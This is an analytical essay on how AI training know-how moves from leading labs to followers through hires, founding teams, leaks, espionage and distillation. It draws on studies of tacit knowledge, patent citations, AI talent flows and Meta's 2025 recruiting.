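# How AI Know-How Spreads Through Researcher Moves, Leaks and Espionage

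## What AI know-how consists of and how it reaches other labs

AI know-how is the knowledge a company needs to build and run a large AI model, beyond the chips, electricity and raw data. It covers the model's design, the choice and cleaning of its training data, the settings of a training run and the judgement of the people who supervise that run. AI companies publish some of this knowledge and keep the rest secret, but the secrets still reach other companies through espionage and through staff who change jobs, talk or occasionally copy files. A *leader* is a lab whose models are at or near the most capable of their time, and a *follower* is a lab that trails a leader and can learn from it. In late 2026, the usual examples of leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The followers include Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and young American firms founded by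 people who used to work for the leaders.

### Where private methods sit in the making of a model

A large language model consists mostly of numbers, its *weights*, which are set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training in stages. Developers first collect text, images and other material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and balance the sources. During pre-training they run billions or trillions of examples through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, staff train the base model further on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers and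 supply the rewards automatically. Since the start of 2025, more of the improvement in models has come from post-training and from letting them compute for longer when they answer. A model's *training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

A lab can keep its choices at every stage secret, including which web pages it threw out, how its engineers kept a run on 100,000 chips from failing halfway, which problems they set during reinforcement learning and how they graded the answers. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, that improvements to pre-training have brought large and durable gains, but that many people on a research team need to know them in order to use them. Post-training methods, they write, take few resources to apply, so even a small team can benefit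 from them if it has somebody else's base model to work on. Labs increasingly leave both kinds of advance unpublished for commercial reasons, as Barnett and Scher (2025) observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.

Researchers usually judge a method by its *compute efficiency*, meaning how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of training compute. According to figures cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Part of such a gain is *shared progress*, from methods that labs across the field come to use, and part is *private technique*, which only one lab has. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the two for 809 models released between October 2022 and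 March 2025. They related each model's score on a broad knowledge test to its training compute, release period and developer. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. These developer factors measure private technique only loosely, because they also include the effects of good datasets and of stronger models used as teachers, which a departing engineer can't carry in her head.

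### The forms of know-how

Some of the most valuable know-how is very small. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He was asking the US government for protection at the time, so he had a reason to make the secrets sound valuable and easy to steal. But the specialists RAND brought together for its study also said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the design most large models now share, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

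A lab may not need to be told an idea to reproduce it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that researchers have reproduced breakthroughs from very little information about how they worked. Once OpenAI had shown that a model could improve its answers by reasoning at length first, every other lab knew what to try. An idea loses its value when a better method replaces it or another lab finds it independently, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate takes anywhere from weeks to years. The transformer, the attention-based design that Google researchers published in 2017, is still in use, while a trick for tuning one model may not work on the next.

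A detailed recipe specifies the data mixture, the order of the training stages and many numerical settings. It is easiest to transfer as a document, because someone who worked on it can probably rebuild the outline from memory but far fewer of the numbers. A recipient without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out can do little with it except sell it to a lab that has them. Labs revise their recipes with every model, so most of the detail probably becomes outdated within a year or so.

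Leading labs also know which approaches failed, and that knowledge may save a follower more money than the recipe does. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of its released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research and generating synthetic data. A competitor who learns what works can skip much of the exploration. It is hard to say how much, because the estimate covers one company in one year and a follower may still have to generate its own synthetic data. A researcher can tell a competitor in one sentence that an approach failed, but the evidence remains in the original lab's experiment logs. An approach that failed will usually keep failing until models grow much larger or the hardware changes, after which the old result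 can mislead.

Source code and hardware designs spread as files. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, too much for anyone to memorise, and it depends on the chips and internal tools of the lab that wrote it. A rival who obtains the code has to rewrite much of it before it becomes outdated. Designs for chips and data centres, such as the layout of a processor or the network that links thousands of processors, are useless without a company to manufacture or build them. These designs should keep their value longer than most training methods, because companies replace hardware over years rather than months.

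Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips to run them can use the model at once, without needing to understand it. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, outsiders built an ecosystem of derivative models on them (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). But weights are enormous files. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) assumed two terabytes for a leader's weights and one kilobyte for a useful share of the month's most important algorithmic secrets. He thought that around 1,000 employees had broad access to those secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. These are a forecaster's guesses, but the difference in size would still be huge if he were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

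Weights also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI expects any capability that appears at the frontier to be widely available in less than a year. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner conceded that the theft of GPT-4's weights would hardly matter, but he worried more about theft of the methods that labs were then developing. Unlike the weights of a single model, a stolen training method can improve every model that the thief builds afterwards.

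*Tacit knowledge* is skill and judgement that people have not written down and pass on mainly by working together. An engineer who has supervised many large training runs can tell a harmless fluctuation in the error curve from the start of a collapse. A researcher develops a sense of which results from small experiments will still hold at a thousand times the scale. An hour's conversation conveys little of this, so it moves only when the person does. It probably stays useful longer than other kinds of know-how, because judgement about experiments still applies after particular methods are replaced, though someone who has spent two or three years away from the largest runs will have lost touch with a lot.

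Know-how can take several of these forms at once. A training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an outsider could then obtain it by copying the code, stealing the document or getting somebody to reveal it in conversation.

### The channels through people, and the other routes

Much of the movement is lawful. Researchers leave a leader to found a company, or a follower recruits them. Economists call it *learning by hiring* when a firm gains outside know-how from recruits who worked where it originated. Other researchers, called *returnees*, move back to their home country after studying or working abroad. Founders, recruits and returnees all bring tacit knowledge and whatever ideas and failed experiments they remember. A *trade secret* is information that is valuable because it is not generally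 known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Trade-secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge and skill, as scholarship cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* explains.

Know-how also gets out against its owner's wishes. In a leak, someone with legitimate access discloses it to people who should not have it, often without meaning any harm, as in a remark at a party or a conference slide that reveals too much. In the theft cases that have reached court, an insider has typically copied files. In espionage, a state or a rival company recruits an employee, plants one, or breaks into the computers. The line between theft and espionage is blurry in practice, because an engineer who copies files may or may not already have a recipient for them. RAND's specialists rated attacks through people, and attacks that exploit lapses in the handling of staff, as highly feasible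 for every class of attacker from amateurs to the best-equipped states. Their ratings concern what an attacker could do and are little evidence of how often such attacks happen.

Followers can also learn without an insider. They read papers and technical reports, although *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* notes that leading companies release fewer of these. They study *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes these from open-source models, which also come with the training data and code. Weights alone disclose only part of the method, and none of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full data recipe. Another method is *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires access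 to the stronger model but no knowledge of how that model was built. Researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though distillation cannot directly push capabilities beyond the existing frontier. A follower may also find a method independently, since its researchers start from the same published work and run into the same problems.

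### Lag and counterfactual delay

*Lag* is the time a follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leader does. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it for open-weight models as the number of days from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched a model's score to when that model's weights became public. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

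How far open models lag behind the leading ones depends on the test. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a gap of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8 to 10 months where the test data were private and only 4 to 6 months where they were public. As Raschka acknowledges, the leaders may also have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models, in which case the true lag is longer than these figures.

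A lag of four months does not explain why the follower is not ten months behind. Proof that knowledge moved does not explain it either, because the follower might have read the same thing in a paper a few weeks later. The quantity of interest is the *counterfactual delay*: how much later a follower would have reached the same point with one channel closed and the others still open. In symbols, for a channel $c$,

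$$D_c = T_{-c} - T,$$

where $T$ is the date on which the follower actually got there and $T_{-c}$ the date on which it would have done so without that channel. Suppose that a new recruit brings a method in March and the follower's model catches up in June. If the follower's own team would have found the method in May and caught up in August, the hire gained the company two months. The central question about departures, hires, returns, leaks, theft and espionage is how large $D_c$ is for each, and any answer is an estimate, since nobody can observe $T_{-c}$.

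A secret's effect on compute efficiency gives a rough estimate of how much time it saves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress is about threefold a year and that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, for a combined factor of 15. A follower that keeps pace with both trends can make up for lacking a secret that triples compute efficiency in about five months (ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 0.4 years). A follower that cannot get more chips has only algorithmic progress to rely on and needs a full year. The same secret can therefore save more than twice as much time for a lab that is short of hardware, provided the lab has enough to use it.

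The delay from closing two channels together can't be calculated by adding the delays from closing each one alone. If a recruit and a leaked document both bring a follower the same idea, closing either channel alone causes no delay, while closing both might delay the follower by a year. But if a stolen recipe is useless without an experienced engineer to run it, the follower loses the whole gain when either channel is closed, so adding the two delays would count that gain twice.

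## What a researcher carries to a new employer

A researcher who leaves a leading AI lab for an existing rival takes what she remembers and what she knows how to do. How much the rival can use depends on her old job, what she tells her new colleagues, and the people, code and chips the rival already has. Sociologists and economists have studied such transfers closely in laser laboratories and semiconductor companies. The evidence from AI is thinner and consists mostly of employment records, press reports about who moved, and a published guess at what inside access is worth.

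### A hire, step by step

Suppose an engineer spends two years working on reinforcement learning at a leader and then takes a job at a follower. She knows her own project in detail, including the experiments that failed. She knows much less about the data team's work, because labs restrict some secrets to the people who need them. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders (2026) guess that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the company's chief executive. If so, a single recruit can give the follower much of what the leader knows, and a second one from the same team adds little.

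When a researcher arrives at a new employer, her colleagues will want to know how her old team did things. The law lets her use her general skill but not her old employer's trade secrets. She can pass on a lot without describing her old team's work. If her new team is choosing among ten experiments and she argues for two, the others learn what she expects to work, and some will guess why. She may not know herself whether a hunch comes from general experience or from one confidential result. She may also hold back because she still owns shares in the old company, has friends there or worries about a lawsuit.

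Her colleagues then have to make sense of what she tells them. Economists call a firm's ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge its *absorptive capacity*, and it grows with the firm's own experience in the field. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, note the paradox that firms look for outside knowledge when they are far behind, but firms with some experience are best placed to take it in. A team that has run reinforcement learning on a large model will see at once why a certain way of grading answers matters, while a team that hasn't must first build the basic system, and by then her advice may be out of date.

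She also arrives without the code. At the old lab, internal tools launched her experiments, caught hardware faults and compared results, but other people wrote many of them and she never had reason to study how they worked. Her new employer has to write its own tools or adapt the ones it has. Settings that suit a run on 100,000 chips may also be wrong for one on 10,000, and a method that pays off only in very large runs is no use to a lab that can't afford them. Post-training tricks are easier to use straight away.

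Meanwhile her knowledge loses value, because the follower would have kept improving without her. Suppose she knows methods that would halve the compute the follower needs. At the rate of algorithmic progress in the RAND estimates, about threefold a year, a follower with a fixed stock of chips would get equally far by itself in

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 3} \approx 0.63 \text{ years},$$

or about seven and a half months. That is the most the hire can save, and only if she starts the next day and her team applies everything immediately. If she first has to sit out a six-month non-compete period, as some Google DeepMind researchers reportedly do according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, about a month and a half is left. The sum assumes that the follower would have found the same methods or equally good ones.

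### Why tacit knowledge needs contact

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the classic study of how tacit knowledge spreads, examined how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in early 1970, after keeping it classified for two years. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to in the summer of 1971. He interviewed their staff at length, and later the staff of the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain. Because it is obvious whether a laser works, he could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the know-how.

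Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. The laboratories that got a laser working had all visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on somebody from such a laboratory. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described a detail that people missed when they worked from the articles. The lead from a big capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long one had too much inductance, which resisted the sudden surge of current the laser needed. Visitors to a working laboratory saw the capacitor mounted on a metal frame close to the electrode and built the same thing. People who had only the circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers didn't work.

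The experts often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory handed over equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one group found impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked perfectly. Collins thought that cooperation among the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 in this case, but most of them saw each other as competitors. Some scientists answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing, and one admitted to having "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

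Only four of the twelve transfers that Collins traced involved a person moving for a long period. The others happened through visits and telephone calls. So acquiring tacit knowledge requires contact with people who have it, but those people don't have to change employer. Because competing AI labs don't let each other's engineers observe their training runs, hiring is the most obvious lawful way to get a comparable amount of contact.

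The comparison with lasers is limited because software records far more of what its makers did than a circuit diagram does. An engineer who had a lab's complete code and settings would probably need less help than the British physicists did. But a recruit who follows the rules brings no files, so her new team has to rediscover whatever she never noticed or never thought to mention. Collins also found laboratories that hardly needed outside knowledge. The British defence laboratory and a French one seem not to have thought of the simpler laser design, but they were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. A recruit from the Canadian laboratory would have saved them a few months at best.

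### What firms learn from the people they hire

Collins could interview nearly everyone involved. Economists who wanted larger samples turned to patents, which name their inventors and cite the earlier patents they build on. Researchers can use these records to follow an engineer from one company to the next and check whether the new employer begins to cite the old one's patents.

In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) studied important semiconductor patents and the engineers who held them. They found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, especially Silicon Valley. In those regions, engineers often moved between companies but seldom left the area. This is what you would expect if know-how travels with engineers. But engineers in the same valley also share suppliers, former classmates and lunch places, so the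 pattern can't show how much of the flow depends on job changes.

Song and colleagues studied followers. They took every engineer named on a Korean or Taiwanese semiconductor patent between 1975 and 1995 and searched for the same names on earlier American patents. From 78 probable matches they kept 28 engineers, who had filed 72 patents before they moved and 82 afterwards. They then compared the patents these engineers cited in their new jobs with uncited patents of similar type and date, and found that the engineers built on the work of their former American employers. Korea and Taiwan received no American semiconductor patents in 1983, but received 386 and 267 respectively in 1997. Samsung entered the market for advanced memory chips in 1983 and developed the first 256-megabit memory chip in 1994.

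Interviews in both countries support the idea that the engineers played a significant part in the catch-up. But 28 people with patents on both sides of the Pacific are a small and unusual group, and Korean and Taiwanese firms were also learning through subsidiaries in the United States, so the engineers may not account for all of it.

In a companion paper, *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied engineers who left American firms for foreign ones to find out when a move transfers the most knowledge. Transfer was more likely when the hiring firm was less tied to its own past technology, when the recruit's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the recruit worked outside the firm's core business. Moves across borders transferred knowledge about as well as moves within a country. If the same holds for AI, a hire from one language-model lab to another should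 often transfer less than readers of the headlines would expect, because the two labs already know similar things and the recruit works in the core business. A lab trying to catch up would probably learn more by hiring a specialist in something it has not yet tried.

A problem for this whole line of research is that a firm may hire an inventor because it has already decided to work on her subject, in which case it would have cited her patents more often anyway. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2010) found that hiring firms did cite a future recruit's patents more than comparable ones before she arrived. To correct for this, they compared the change in citations from before to after the move with the change for matched patents by other inventors. By this measure, the hiring firm's use of the recruit's earlier inventions still rose by about 202%, or 219% in the 2011 version of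 the paper. In absolute terms, the firm's citations to each patent rose from 0.014 to 0.040 a year, or from about one every seventy years to one every twenty-five.

For AI labs, the source of those extra citations matters more than the total. Almost half came from the recruit, who was continuing her own earlier work. Singh and Agrawal found that employees other than the recruit and her collaborators accounted for only a third of the increase, and that the recruit's own role remained large over time. Much of the firm's apparent learning is therefore the recruit using what she already knew. The firm benefits while she stays but may lose a lot if she leaves.

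Patents are an awkward measure here because they record ideas that somebody chose to disclose, and the labs don't publish their most valuable know-how. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) instead tracked the performance of star analysts, who judge companies' prospects for investment banks, after they changed employers. Their performance dropped at once and stayed lower for at least five years. The drop was worst for those who moved alone and those who joined a weaker firm. Analysts who brought teammates along, or who moved to a stronger firm, showed no significant decline.

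A researcher who leaves a leader for a follower usually makes the kind of move that went worst for the analysts. She gives up better tools, more chips and colleagues who knew how she worked. An AI researcher's skill may depend less on her employer than a stock analyst's does, but it could equally depend more, since she needs computing clusters and an analyst doesn't. Still, the analyst finding gives a follower a good reason to hire several members of a team together.

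### Two studies of AI workers

Both of the large studies of AI workers draw on Revelio Labs, a company that compiles employment histories from online profiles. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, started from about 535 million employment records in 58 countries and reconstructed the moves of AI workers between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They counted a job as an AI job if its title or description contained one of 213 terms. For each year they then gave every company a score for its position in the network, using PageRank, a formula that Google originally developed for ranking web pages:

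$$PR_i = \frac{1-\alpha}{N} + \alpha \sum_j PR_j \, \frac{w_{ji}}{s_j}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of companies, $w_{ji}$ is the number of AI workers who moved from company $j$ to company $i$ in that year, $s_j$ is the number who left $j$ for any company in the network, and $\alpha$ is 0.85. A company scores highly if it attracts many of the people who leave other high-scoring companies. In the United States in 2022, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple led the ranking, and JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were also in the top ten.

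When a company's score was one standard deviation higher, its enterprise value (roughly the cost of buying the whole business) was about 2.3% higher a year later. Li and colleagues adjusted for the number of AI workers and other staff, for assets and for lasting differences between companies. They also found that companies that climbed the ranking sharply were worth about 10% more in the following years than similar companies that did not, although the margin of error runs from under 1% to about 21%. The effect on earnings was less clear.

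A central position may raise a company's value because recruits bring know-how from other strong firms. It may also be a sign that the company is doing well, which attracts both good applicants and investors. Li and colleagues acknowledge this second explanation and cannot rule it out with their data.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, came closer to the question of what recruits bring. They studied 3,502 American listed companies from 2010 to 2023 and the nearly 16,000 organisations from which these had hired AI workers. Their main measure was the AI intensity of a company's hiring sources,

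$$\text{AI pool} = \sum_i a_i \, p_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the share of source $i$'s workforce that does AI work and $p_i$ is the share of the company's AI recruits who came from $i$. They then related this measure to sales, allowing for the company's own capital, materials and staff. The effect was small, about 0.5% by their account. In their kind of model that means a company whose sources are twice as AI-intensive sells around a third of a per cent more with the same inputs. Since AI workers made up only about 0.2% of the workforce, the authors argue that the effect per worker is two to three times that of hiring from firms rich in ordinary IT staff.

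Wang and colleagues found that the gain depended on how the previous employer was organised. Companies benefited from hiring people from firms with flat hierarchies and a habit of quick experiments, but gained little from hiring from other firms. The researchers think that people at such firms do a wider range of work and learn more that is useful elsewhere. Recruits from these firms did hold more varied job titles and received larger pay rises when they moved.

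The measure of flatness is questionable, however. Wang and colleagues divide a firm's number of employees by its number of management levels, up to a maximum of twelve. A company of 100,000 people with all twelve levels scores 8,333, and a start-up of 60 people with two levels scores 30. The supposed benefit of flat organisations could therefore be largely a benefit of big ones. The measure of quick experimentation doesn't support the result, because it was no longer significant once Wang and colleagues put both measures into the same calculation.

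Neither study can show whether techniques move between frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout both periods, so they are missing from the first study and could appear in the second only as places people left. Google DeepMind is not separated from Alphabet. A bank employee who builds fraud detectors counts the same as someone who runs the pre-training of a frontier model. The data also end before most of the current competition over large language models. The most important limitation is that the outcomes are market value and sales, which Li and colleagues say do not directly capture knowledge transfer. A proper test would require a list of the methods each lab used before and after a given hire, which the labs keep secret.

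### What inside access may be worth

No such list is available, but people who know the labs can offer informed guesses. Buck, the Redwood post's first author, considered how useful it would be to know now everything he would know some months later. In May 2026, he guessed that a 2.5-month lead would be as useful to him as a job at a frontier company. That was close to the median answer of the AI company staff he had asked, but he was not very sure of the figure and called for a proper survey.

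Buck was answering a different question from what a follower gains from a recruit. He is a well-connected outsider who talks to lab researchers all the time and hears the rumours, so he already has some of what a newcomer would learn. A team without those contacts would gain more. He was also asking about information that helps make AI safe, so he ranked knowledge of safety training and of how companies behave first, early news of what models can do second, and algorithms and architecture last. A follower that wants to build a better model would care most about algorithms and architecture.

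One of his reasons for ranking algorithms last would also matter to a follower. He doubts that the companies have many large technical secrets, because open-weight models are not far behind despite having less compute and worse data. Buck and Anders add in a note that these models were probably trained with a lot of distillation. If so, the small gap in test scores understates the gap in methods.

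Their examples suggest that the value of inside knowledge changes a lot over time. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and had its first reasoning model, o1, for about ten months before releasing it in September 2024. Someone who left OpenAI for a follower in early 2024 with a working knowledge of the o1 project could have given the follower a head start of more than half a year. A year later, the same person would have had much less to offer on the subject, since DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model in January 2025. Buck and Anders think competition now leads labs to release models sooner, which shortens the possible head start. They expect it to lengthen again if one company pulls clearly ahead and feels less pressure to release.

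The 2.5-month figure also leaves out skill, because the post deals only with information. An experienced engineer can be worth more to a follower than everything she could write down. But a lab that learns something 2.5 months early won't necessarily build it 2.5 months early, particularly if it has to wait for chips. So adjusting a follower's lag by 2.5 months doesn't show how far behind it would have been without its recruits.

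### Meta's recruits of 2025

Meta's 2025 hiring campaign looks like a good test of how much recruits can do. Facebook's owner was behind in AI but had a great deal of money, and it hired from the leader. Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025*, an automatically compiled list of moves reported in the press, includes twelve researchers who went from OpenAI to Meta that year. The list is incomplete and nobody has checked it by hand, but it links its main entries to established outlets. It cites Reuters for the hiring of Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai together from OpenAI's Zurich office in June, and Bloomberg for Shengjia Zhao, who arrived the same month and became chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence group in July. Meta also hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, according to Axios's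 *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

Meta reportedly offered leading researchers between $200 million and $500 million, according to Wang and colleagues, at a time when some of OpenAI's top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. Meta may not have paid these sums, but even the lower figure makes some sense next to the cost of research. If Meta's research computing bill was like OpenAI's, which was $5 billion in 2024, a recruit who cut it by 4% would have saved $200 million. Companies also pay for a researcher's future ideas, for the other people she attracts and to keep her away from a competitor, so we can infer little from the offers about how much secret know-how Meta thought it was buying.

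If a dozen recruits could bring a leader's methods with them, Meta should have closed much of the gap within about a year. In late 2026, people still usually named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leaders. That counts against the strongest version of the idea, that a follower can become a leader by hiring. The recruits may still have made a difference, because Meta could have cut its lag by several months and remained behind.

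Too much else changed at Meta at the same time to isolate the recruits' contribution. The company set up the superintelligence group under Alexandr Wang and, in October 2025, laid off more than 600 people in its AI division. Several of the expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Keenable, citing Wired, lists Angela Fan's move from Meta to OpenAI in July 2025. If the recruits resembled the inventors that Singh and Agrawal studied, Meta lost a large part of what it had hoped to gain from each one who left.

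Methods also improved everywhere in the meantime. If the compute needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, as it had earlier, a lab that kept up with the field would have become more than four times as efficient between mid-2025 and late 2026. Estimating the counterfactual delay would require knowing how well Meta would have done with the same chips, reorganisation and published research but without those twelve people, which cannot be observed. The nearest substitute would be a record, which only Meta could compile, of the methods it adopted soon after each recruit arrived and had not been working on before.

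### Who moves and who stays

The labour market was already busy before Meta's campaign. The venture capital firm SignalFire analysed hiring across the industry in a report that Nolan covered in June 2025, before most of Meta's recruits had moved. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favour.

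These figures cover all employees, most of whom never knew a valuable secret, and we can't tell from the ratios how many people moved. But a lab that loses between a fifth and a third of its recent recruits can hardly count on keeping a method secret for long if many of its staff know it. OpenAI seems to have understood this danger. It reportedly offered researchers more than $2 million in retention bonuses, plus $20 million or more in equity, to stop them from joining Sutskever.

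In June 2026 the prominent departures were from Google DeepMind. Axios reported that Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left for OpenAI and that John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went to Anthropic. Keenable's list, citing TechCrunch, adds Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who also went to Anthropic. Both had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. If AI researchers are like the stock analysts, these three should lose less productivity by moving as a group than Shazeer would by moving alone. Training language models may not be what they know best, though, and Anthropic may have wanted them for scientific work that it had done less of before.

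The next month, Axios reported, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, and was set to rejoin OpenAI to work on using AI systems to improve later ones. She was the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up within a year.

All five of these researchers chose OpenAI or Anthropic. Money is one reason, since employees wanted shares in both companies before they went public. Top researchers also told Axios that they care about the freedom to pursue their own approach and about computing power, which the leading companies have the most of. Li and colleagues found a similar concentration among listed companies, where the 10% of firms that hired the most AI workers made 56% of all AI hires in 2010 and 73% in 2022.

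When Shazeer moves from Google to OpenAI, one leading lab may learn something from another, and the gap between them may shrink. Labs further behind gain nothing directly, and they can lose researchers themselves, as Thinking Machines lost Weng. Frequent job changes at the leading labs are therefore poor evidence that know-how is reaching the labs behind them. The direction of the moves is better evidence than their number, and in mid-2026 many of the best-known researchers were moving towards the leading labs.

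## Departures that found rival labs

Some researchers leave a leading lab to start a company, usually with colleagues. Anthropic began this way and is now a leading lab. Other companies with equally distinguished founders raised hundreds of millions of dollars but lost those founders to larger companies within three years.

### What a founding team carries

Founders of a rival lab can pick colleagues who together know all of their old lab's work, including the data, the long training runs and the post-training, whereas a single recruit knows only her own part. Such a group can rebuild most of a recipe from memory and make sensible guesses at the rest. They also know which of their old employer's choices were mistakes and can avoid repeating them.

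The group's members also already agree on how to run an experiment and how much evidence they need before they try something at full scale. A lone recruit has to convince colleagues who have their own methods. A founding team is more like the stock analysts who changed banks with their teammates and kept up their performance, though it too has to leave its old lab's code behind.

A leading lab's reputation helps its former researchers raise money, because investors can't inspect a model that doesn't exist yet and so judge the founders by their earlier work. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a company that four former Google AI leaders founded to build AI that runs experiments. A seed round, normally a start-up's first outside investment, is typically a few million dollars. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind,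 founded Ineffable Intelligence, which was valued at $5 billion by September 2026, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Silver wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, and his new "cofounders" include other DeepMind veterans. Labs use the money to buy computing power, so it is hard to tell later whether a lab did well because of its founders' knowledge or its computing power.

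For a lab founded by departing researchers, the counterfactual delay is better measured against a company that started at about the same time with similar funding, but whose founders never worked at a leading lab. Without the departure, the new lab would not exist, so there is no date on which it would have caught up.

### Spin-offs in cars and computer chips

Older industries offer many such comparisons. In *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, Klepper (2009) traced the origins of the 714 companies that started making cars in the United States between 1895 and 1925. Of these, 142 were *spin-offs*, firms whose founders had worked for another firm in the same industry, and 348 were start-ups whose founders were new to the industry. The other 224 came from established businesses, such as makers of carriages, bicycles and engines.

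Klepper measured success mainly by survival. In any year, a spin-off was 34% less likely to leave the industry than a newcomer's start-up, and the established businesses did about as well as the spin-offs. The most successful were nine spin-offs that came from leading car makers and started with the most capital. Each year, they were 87% less likely to leave than comparable spin-offs. If an ordinary spin-off had a 15% chance of closing each year, one of these had a 2% chance. After ten years, about four in five of them would still be making cars, against one in five of the others. With only nine firms, the estimate is rough, and the true reduction could be from about 60% to 95%.

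In integrated circuits, Klepper found that spin-offs from the top 20 producers had an 84% lower risk of leaving the industry than other entrants. But he could trace most founders only for companies with enough sales to appear on an industry list, and some spin-offs of leading firms probably failed before they were large enough to be listed. He acknowledges that this could make the advantage look bigger than it was.

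Klepper's explanation is that senior staff at a good firm learn how to organise the work, then repeat what they learned when they start their own companies. The chip makers offer some support. Fairchild Semiconductor, the ancestor of nearly every chip company in Silicon Valley, pioneered circuits made on a single piece of semiconductor. In Silicon Valley, 92% of new entrants made such circuits from the start, compared with 47% elsewhere. Only 13% of the companies that started with something else ever switched. If AI labs are similar, a lab that starts with up-to-date methods has an advantage that others don't easily make up later.

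Capital is another possible explanation. About 27% of Detroit spin-offs from leading car makers started with at least $300,000, compared with around 5% of other new car companies. Klepper treats a large initial size as a sign of competence, but investors may have trusted people from famous firms, and their money may then have kept the new firms alive. Leading firms may also attract able people who would have built good companies anyway. *Scaling Production*, a later re-examination of Detroit's rise, disputes Klepper's account and notes that it relies mainly on how long firms survived.

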